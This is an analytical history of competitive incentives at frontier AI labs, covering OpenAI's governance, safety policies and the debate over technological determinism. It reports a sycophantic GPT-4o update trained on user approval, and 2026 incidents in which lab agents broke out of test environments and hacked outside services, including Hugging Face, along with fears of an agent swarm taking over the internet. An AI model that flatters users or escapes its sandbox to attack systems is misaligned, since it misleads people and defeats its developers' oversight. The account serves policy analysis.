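In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit whose research would be "free from financial obligations" and could therefore focus on benefiting people. It encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

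In 2017 OpenAI's founders looked for much more money to compete with Google and other for-profit companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. They fell out over who would be in control. Sam Altman, who later became chief executive, testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk left the board in February 2018.

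In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

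Besides sharing the wealth, the cap was meant to weaken the incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited gains, as OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million and can receive at most 100 times that, or $1 billion. A cautious plan would make the stake worth $1 billion, while a reckless one has a 50% chance of making it worth $3 billion and a 50% chance of making it worthless. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth $1.5 billion on average. With the cap, it is worth $500 million, so the investor prefers caution. But if all the stake's possible values were a tenth as large, the cap would never apply, and the investor would prefer the reckless plan. A cap this high therefore does not discourage ordinary commercial haste.

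Microsoft became the main investor, with $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It had competitive worries of its own. GeekWire reports an email of April 2022 in which Satya Nadella, its chief executive, wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software of its early personal computers.)

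OpenAI needed more capital than its donors provided. It said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, far short of the promised $1 billion. SFist mentions evidence that even Musk, who later sued over the for-profit arm, agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed one with major investors.

Personal ambition was also a motive. Fortune (2026), citing the judge's order, reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" His stake had grown to about $30 billion by the time Musk's lawyer questioned him about it, according to Local News Matters. But OpenAI had to compete for staff, which gave it a reason to hand out shares whatever its leaders wanted. Money didn't decide everything, though. Ilya Sutskever, its first research director, testified that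 he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join the nonprofit, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

OpenAI needed billions only because it wanted to build the most capable systems itself. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, said at the trial that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power but the mission did not necessarily (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). An OpenAI that studied other companies' models could have run on donations, though it would not have been a frontier lab. Funding was the selection mechanism here, since anyone who refused investors' money dropped out of the group whose choices later mattered most.

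### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lab that would gladly help the winner has low enmity, which makes a race safer.

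But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions for its promise to stop competing are met. Suppose it thinks a rival has a 60% chance of success within two years and that it has a 65% chance itself. It can then say the rival isn't ahead and keep competing. If the rival has made the same promise and is equally confident, both keep competing. The promise binds a lab only if it admits that a rival it trusts is ahead. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, which gives it a reason never to fall behind.

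OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, writing instead that OpenAI expected periods of working with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before proceeding. He promised to be open about why OpenAI's principles change, but gave no reason for this omission. Commercial pressure may explain it. The reason could also be that the founders had pictured a single project pulling clearly ahead, and by 2026 several labs were close together. The charter was still on OpenAI's website months later, so the company had not clearly withdrawn the promise.

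The decline in openness also has two explanations. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. It had already predicted in its charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. Because both were reasons to withhold information, nobody can tell from the secrecy alone how much each mattered.

### Five days in November 2023

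On paper, OpenAI's board had more freedom than most boards. It answered to no shareholders, and Microsoft had no seat on it. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Tasha McCauley testified that she and three other OpenAI directors were worried about Sam Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior staff, according to The Mendocino Voice. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, also a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman denied trying to deceive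 the board.

Within 24 hours, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's people, according to The American Bazaar. On 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

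The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Altman returned after five days, and McCauley, Sutskever and Helen Toner left the board. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer said during questioning that Altman's conditions for returning had included a new board, vetted with Nadella's approval. Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. GeekWire reports that he said OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and the board could have ignored his advice. The board later appointed someone he had suggested.

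The directors kept their legal power to refuse, but most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. If 700 people had left, the board would have controlled an organisation of about 70, and much the same research would have continued inside an ordinary company. This was close to what Critch meant by a robust process, one that continues when a participant drops out. McCauley had believed that OpenAI's structure could resist investors, but it offered little protection against employees who were also shareholders and could work elsewhere.

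The reasons so many people signed are less clear. They may have wanted to protect their shares or simply liked Altman. Someone who cared only about the mission might also have signed, since the board had barely explained a decision that could have ended the lab. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. According to California Insider, Nadella testified that he offered the jobs because employees already planned to quit en masse. If so, his offer made the revolt easier but didn't start it.

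The record supports the conclusion that OpenAI's directors could not remove the chief executive once the staff and the main investor objected. The common account of a fight between safety and profit goes further than the evidence. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety, finances or the pace of development. OpenAI had commissioned the review, so its finding isn't conclusive. McCauley's testimony also links trust to safety, because a board that can't believe its chief executive can't oversee safety.

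### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had been testing a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, since 2021 but had not released it for general use. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the company had more reputation to lose than a small company and had to move more conservatively.

That caution soon weakened. The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 it reported that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Two days later its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value, after people noticed a factual mistake in an advertisement for Bard. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories. Bloomberg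 reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it was not ready.

This is roughly what the race models predict, since one company moved and its rival cut its precautions to catch up. Google may also have revised its view of the risk. ChatGPT made plenty of mistakes and the public forgave them, which gave any company that had honestly overestimated the damage from a flawed chatbot a good reason to change its mind. Google's earlier caution also had a commercial motive, because an unreliable chatbot could have harmed its very profitable search business. Profit can explain its behaviour both before ChatGPT and afterwards, when waiting had become riskier for the business.

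Anthropic is a cleaner comparison because it had no search business to protect. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. ChatGPT's release set one off a few months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Holding Claude back may have delayed the race slightly, but Anthropic gave up the chance to be first.

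Testing periods also seem to have become shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some of OpenAI's testers now had only days to assess a new model, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both accounts can be true, and the length of testing isn't enough to tell how much the testers missed.

### A safety requirement that depends on rivals

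In April 2025, OpenAI made allowance for pressure from rivals in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that requires certain safeguards before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

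There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a weapon and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of them. If no other model could help, the safeguards prevent 90 attempts. If a rival's model is just as capable and has no safeguards, those 90 people can use it instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent almost nothing while still inconveniencing honest customers.

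The argument is weaker if the rival's model is less capable, or if some of the 90 wouldn't switch. It becomes dangerous when every lab accepts it. The first lab to drop its safeguards gives the second a reason to weaken its own, and the third can then cite both. If the first lab later restores its safeguards, the people it turns away can still use the other labs' models.

On the other hand, a rival gains less by relaxing its safeguards first if it expects OpenAI to follow. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat to copy a careless lab kept both labs careful in the same way. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival limits the damage if the threat doesn't deter the rival, but also makes the threat milder.

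OpenAI announced no adjustment under the clause in 2025, so there is no evidence yet of how it would apply the conditions. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote to its own policy in October 2024, and it revised that policy again in 2026. Because the two labs have different owners and reputations, pressure they both face is a better explanation for the similar exceptions than one leader's ambition. Another possible explanation is that both labs found the argument about the 90 people convincing.

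### A model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days users were mocking the model for praising almost anything. They posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

OpenAI published two accounts of why the update made ChatGPT flatter users. A lab trains a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People often like agreement, so the new score favoured flattery. It also weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

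A small change in how much users' approval counts in training can have a large effect on a model. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer gets 8 on the main score and 6 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If users' approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.9. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 7. Above 40%, training consistently pushes the model toward flattery, although nobody at the company has asked for that.

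Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that the users in the trial had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, which is a commercial reason to prefer the update.

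OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. The version had done well on the company's own measures of what users wanted, but OpenAI gave it up because the flaw had become embarrassing and many people who depended on the product complained. Market pressure made the product safer, and did so quickly. It worked because customers could see the flaw in a single conversation, which they can't do with a catastrophic risk.

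Customers wanted different things. OpenAI had earlier responded to complaints about too much flattery. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

OpenAI said the April episode was an honest mistake caused by relying too much on short-term feedback. The record supports that, but incentives still played a role. A company can collect huge amounts of thumbs-up data cheaply, while it may need months to find out whether a conversation did someone any good. The episode fits Christiano's account of getting what is easy to measure, except that people noticed the problem and reversed it.

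### The restructuring of October 2025

By 2024 investors wanted OpenAI to become a more conventional company. In March 2025 the Japanese firm SoftBank led a funding round worth up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's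 own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also apply the principles of the 2018 charter, which presumably include the promise to stop competing.

In exchange, investors got ordinary shares. The deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, GeekWire reports. It left Microsoft with 27% of the company and the Foundation with 26%, according to California Insider. Without the cap, the investor in the earlier example would now choose the reckless plan over the cautious one.

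The OpenAI Foundation's incentives are mixed. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion and presented it as an advantage that they would be worth more as the company succeeds. If the Foundation halted a release and the company lost $100 billion in value, the Foundation would lose $26 billion, slightly more than the $25 billion it first planned to give away. The old structure had this problem too, because the nonprofit owned everything above the caps on investors' returns, so it stood to gain enormously if the company grew large enough.

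Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence supports him. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Only two of the Foundation's directors must be people who don't also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to meet that requirement. The events of 2023 also suggest that a legal right to dismiss people gives less control than it appears to. Stopping one release may be easier than dismissing people, since it doesn't give the whole staff a reason to leave.

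Because OpenAI had started as a charity, two state officials were able to change a deal in which some of the world's largest investors had billions at stake. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI had named all of humanity as its beneficiary. No official has that power over a lab that began as an ordinary company.

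## The dispute over inevitability, 2022 to 2026

The attorneys general of Delaware and California changed the terms on which OpenAI operates, but OpenAI kept building the same technology. Technological determinism is the view that human choices can do little to change the course of technology. Its recent defenders rely on incentives as well as physics. They argue that if a machine is possible and whoever builds it will gain enough, somebody will build it, whatever anyone else decides.

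In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this view to jobs. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to work there. They gain if readers believe them, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

They start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. They argue that an invention soon follows once its prerequisites exist, citing simultaneous inventions such as the telephone. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

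They then argue that a society can refuse a technology when a substitute works nearly as well, as coal and gas do for nuclear power, or when the benefits would take decades to arrive, as with human cloning, but not when the technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, as nuclear weapons do. They put AI that replaces workers in the same class as nuclear weapons, because AI that only assists workers is limited by the number of workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They therefore expect full automation, and they want to speed it up because they also expect it to bring abundance and medical cures.

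Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about. This objection fails because Barnett and colleagues claim to be certain only of the outcome, not when it will happen, and more engineers could bring it about sooner.

### Four claims in one

Barnett and colleagues write that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same route, whatever they choose now. This is a claim about which technologies will exist, the order in which they will appear and the form they will take. Their claim about timing is weaker, since they accept that people can delay a technology or speed it up.

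| Claim | Nuclear weapons | AI that replaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: somebody will build it | Nine countries have them | Some company will build it |
| Order: it comes before or after certain other technologies | They came before satellites | It may come before reliable ways to control it |
| Timing: it arrives at a certain date | 1945 | Perhaps 2030, perhaps 2060 |
| Form and use: people build and use it in a certain way | Nobody has used one in war since 1945 | Employers may or may not use it to replace everyone |

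A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone who thinks automation is certain to arrive may still think its date, design and owners are undecided.

### Whether somebody will build it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim about existence more carefully. Sandberg calls Bostrom's version the technology completion conjecture in *Differential Technology Development*. The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. For example, Leonardo da Vinci imagined a flying machine lifted by a rotating screw, and helicopters arrived a few centuries later. The conjecture concerns capabilities such as flight, not particular machines, and it gives no dates.

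Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks determinism might hold for simple, early technologies but almost certainly fails for later ones, because the number of possible designs grows so quickly. If engineers know 1,000 components and a machine combines ten of them, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible combinations. A million teams each testing one combination a day would need about 50,000 times the age of the universe to test them all. Almost all possible machines will therefore never exist, and the ideas and institutions that guide the search affect which ones do.

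Sandberg accepts that people will never build every possible machine but finds this uninteresting, because he cares about whether a civilisation can get a capability if it wants it. Many designs may provide the same capability. If one combination in a billion could do a certain job, the million teams would probably find one within a few years, but they would almost certainly never succeed if only a single combination could do it.

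Nielsen's argument is therefore weak against the prediction that machines will eventually be able to do most human work. Human brains show that the work is physically possible, and there may be many ways to do it. His argument is much stronger against the idea that such machines can be built in only one way, and two designs that do the same work could differ greatly in safety.

### Refusing something valuable

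Human cloning, which Barnett and colleagues discuss as an apparent counterexample, is a poor test for either side. They say cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage and that only one generation has passed since it became feasible. Sandberg thinks the bans on cloning have worked simply because very few people want it.

Drago objects that this reasoning is unfalsifiable, because anyone can say afterwards that a technology people declined never offered a decisive advantage. He is right unless somebody estimates the advantage without looking at the outcome. The research group AI Impacts has tried something close to this in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases, which appear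 with rough values in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | Global organisations and large countries | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for covid-19 |

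Most of the largest sums would have gone to the public. Nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate, so geoengineering resembles Pigou's lighthouse more than a profitable product that a company turned down. A drug company would also have kept only a small part of the value of ending a pandemic sooner. Nuclear power is better evidence, because companies can sell electricity, but $10 billion a year is less than Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. AI may also pay back investment faster. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, which makes it harder to win political support for regulation.

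Katja Grace of AI Impacts had made a broader case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), three years before the Mechanize essay. She was writing for people who feared that AI could cause human extinction but dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. She listed many fields in which concern about safety or ethics had held back valuable research. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Countries with very different cultures have also mostly avoided genetically altering humans, without any explicit agreement.

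Grace also questioned whether dangerous AI offers its builders a reward at all. In one of her games, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there may be a disaster, in which case each player loses 10 instead. If the chance of disaster is below 45%, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each does best to copy the other, as in the stag hunt. Above 90%, neither wants to build even if the other does.

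Grace made up the payoffs, so these percentages can't be applied to real AI. They do show that the incentive to build a technology depends on how dangerous the builders think it is, and evidence can change their minds. The incentive can therefore disappear without any treaty or ban, which is a problem for Barnett and colleagues' phrase "unavoidable economic incentives".

### Order and timing

Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Other inventions have taken much longer to appear after they became possible. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, yet, as Grace points out, nobody seriously tried to turn mould's effect on bacteria into a drug until 1939, 11 years after Alexander Fleming noticed it.

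The Aztecs are also an awkward example for the essay. Drago notes that they put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. Some historians say they lacked suitable animals to pull carts, but people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas, who had llamas, used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. Whatever the reason, a useful application of a known idea went unused for centuries.

Governments can also bring a technology forward. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project to build atomic bombs and the Apollo moon programme each sped up their technology by at least a decade, though both used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Drago gives AI as another example of a technology brought forward, since OpenAI began with donors who expected no financial return.

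If some technologies can arrive decades early or late, and they don't depend on one another, their order isn't fixed either. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Had they come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. Deliberately changing the order, by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, is called differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Cryptographers are already speeding up a protective technology by developing codes that future quantum computers could not break.

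Solar power is Drago's main example of steering by investment. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar panel falls by about 20% each time total shipments double. A panel that starts at $100 would cost about $21 after seven doublings and $17 after eight. If coal power is as cheap as power from a $20 panel, customers who care only about cost won't buy panels until after the eighth doubling, which won't happen unless somebody buys the earlier panels for another reason. Governments subsidised the early panels, and solar power can now compete with fossil fuels. In Arthur's terms, governments paid early adopters to choose the technology that improved faster. Drago wants investors to do the same for AI that assists workers.

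The comparison has a weakness. Solar panels and coal plants both supply electricity, so solar can outcompete coal by getting cheaper. But an employer who buys AI to assist a worker must still pay the worker. Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour, an AI tool for the worker costs $10, and an AI agent that does the job alone costs $80. The worker with the tool is cheaper, at $50. If experience then cuts the price of both kinds of AI by 90%, the worker with the tool costs $41 and the agent costs $8.

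Assistance can therefore stay ahead only if people add something the agent can't supply, or if customers will pay for a person. Drago concedes that it may not remain competitive at every task. He also proposes AI that represents a single person and uses what that person knows, which his own company, Workshop Labs, is developing. (Both sides of this argument have something to sell.)

### What controls can reach

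Several of the essay's cases are attempts to stop an existing technology from spreading. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and failed. Sandberg agrees that the encryption controls failed, and explains that code was easy to copy and online commerce was growing.

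Both cases are good evidence that a useful secret is hard to keep, but poor evidence about whether people can decline to invent something. Even a useful secret can last a long time. Europeans didn't learn silk-making from China until about the sixth century.

The printing press is a weaker case. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers, and Barnett and colleagues count this as a failure because Protestantism grew anyway. But the monarchs were trying to control what people printed, not to abolish printing, and Spain and Italy stayed Catholic, though censorship may not have been the reason. People who think bans work sometimes cite an Ottoman ban on printing that supposedly lasted until 1727. Sandberg finds little evidence of a comprehensive ban, so the printing press is weak evidence for either side.

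Nuclear weapons give mixed support to the essay. Governments could not keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict the materials and key components, and most countries still have no bomb. Governments also agreed to ban blinding lasers, in a 1995 United Nations protocol, before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg notes, however, that interest in them seems low and that lasers that only dazzle people may partly get around the ban.

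He concludes that bans are more likely to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are about as hard to hide as uranium enrichment plants. A finished model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it as easily as encryption software. Demand is strong at every stage, and no authority covers every lab. A limit would therefore be most likely to work before or during training, and it would weaken as training became cheaper.

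Even a ban that some people evade could slow the labs considerably. Sandberg finds that research and commercial development are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves, because researchers and companies mostly work in the open and avoid legal trouble. Bans on recreational drugs failed to stop people using them but drastically reduced scientific research on them. AI labs that need investors, staff and large customers would likely be as sensitive to a ban as those scientists were.

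### Who decides how AI is used

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* gave the example of an AI assistant for doctors. The assistant could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. Schneier and Sanders add that the technology doesn't require labs to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale or to run them on every web search.

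They point to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built using hydropower, existing public computers and data they had checked they were allowed to use. Apertus shows that an organisation with no need for profit can build a model, but not that it could keep up with labs that spend billions.

Barnett and colleagues could accept much of this, since they also think incentives decide the outcome. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can change those incentives. Some come from laws, such as the taxes that make it cheaper to replace a worker than to hire one. Schneier and Sanders want higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement, and rules that make companies pay for the energy and environmental costs of AI. They oppose slowing AI down, and take China's success with freely available models as a sign that pledges to scale back deployment are futile. But if foreign competition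 can defeat a pledge, it could also weaken any domestic rule that costs companies a lot of money.

How well countries cooperate can change too. Barnett and colleagues infer from past failures that later attempts will also fail, which assumes that people won't get better at making agreements. People have invented methods of cooperation, such as nuclear inspections, just as they have invented machines, and AI could help countries check whether others are keeping their promises. But AI could also help cheats avoid detection, so cooperation may improve, but no one can extrapolate a trend.

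Chance matters more for how a technology is used than for whether it exists. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Gray could have supplied one. Nielsen recalls two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, who each chose not to take a step that could have led to full-scale nuclear war. Nobody could have corrected Petrov's decision afterwards if he had chosen differently.

### What a delay is worth

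Even if the end point is fixed, people may still care a great deal about how they reach it. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, who accepts a milder form of technological determinism, compares the situation to the end of the British Empire. India, Canada and Australia would probably all have become independent eventually. But Canada and Australia separated from Britain slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead.

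The speed of automation could matter in a similar way. Suppose machines take over an entire occupation in which people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. If this happens gradually over 40 years, employers can stop hiring and let everyone retire. If it takes four years, only a tenth of the workers retire in time and the rest lose their jobs.

Postponing a change, as opposed to spreading it out, is useful only if something improves in the meantime. Grace thought that even huge efforts might achieve a delay of only a couple of years, but that this could be very valuable. Safety research would continue, public opinion could shift, and rival governments could change. If there is a 10% chance each year of an agreement that makes AI much safer, two extra years give a 19% chance of one.

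Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three. Mechanize expects people to live on investments, government support and charity instead of wages. Securing those arrangements would take work, and it would be easier while most people still earn wages and governments still depend on their taxes.

Delaying AI also leads to deaths that it could have prevented. Keller wants society to have time to prepare but also worries about children who will die waiting for better technology. Suppose 10 million people die because of a one-year delay, and the feared catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay still saves lives overall, on average, if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. Even if AI would have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur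 each year, a reduction of about 0.75 points would be enough.

These thresholds are low, but Grace lists several reasons why a delay might not reduce the risk. Safety researchers may learn more from advanced systems than from early ones, so it could be better to save the delay for later. Faster progress now might also mean fewer sudden jumps that let one developer get far ahead. And if only the careful developers wait, a less careful one may finish first, in which case the delay would both cause deaths and raise the risk.

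## Attempts to slow down under competition, 2026

Waiting was unusually expensive for AI companies in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. That $70 billion was slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have paid even if its revenue had stopped growing. The full $895 billion equaled 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic needed to grow a great deal more to afford it.

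Other companies were betting on the same growth. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. A decision by the labs to slow down would therefore affect the whole economy.

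### A promise withdrawn and a model held back

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

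The new policy resembles the race in which everyone's capability is public and the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The race is most dangerous when labs are level, but the policy would not require any of them to pause then, because none would have a significant lead.

Yet in the same month Anthropic began holding back Mythos, then its most capable model, largely because it was skilled at hacking. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that the company held it back until June. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The delay was longer than any of the pauses that followed, even though Anthropic had just withdrawn its promise to pause. Its annualised revenue reportedly still grew about sevenfold between January and July, but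 it had other models to sell, so nobody can tell how much it would have earned by releasing Mythos sooner.

### The July letter and the summer pauses

In July, senior employees of several frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that called on the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. It refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Such a statement can ease that pressure only if the labs are in a stag hunt, meaning each would slow down if it expected the others to. It would then work by showing each lab that people at the others would also prefer restraint. This statement required no sacrifice from the labs and did not commit them to anything.

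The pauses that summer followed accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in mid-July and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part.

OpenAI immediately stopped some research runs. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. It still began releasing its next flagship model,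 GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

Anthropic also had accidents. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. A month later it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, though outsiders can't tell how much this set the company back.

None of this is strong evidence that a lab can resist competition. An agent that escapes from a test can also damage its developer's own systems or a customer's, so even a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to stop and fix the fault.

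### Three steps

On 12 September, shortly after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.

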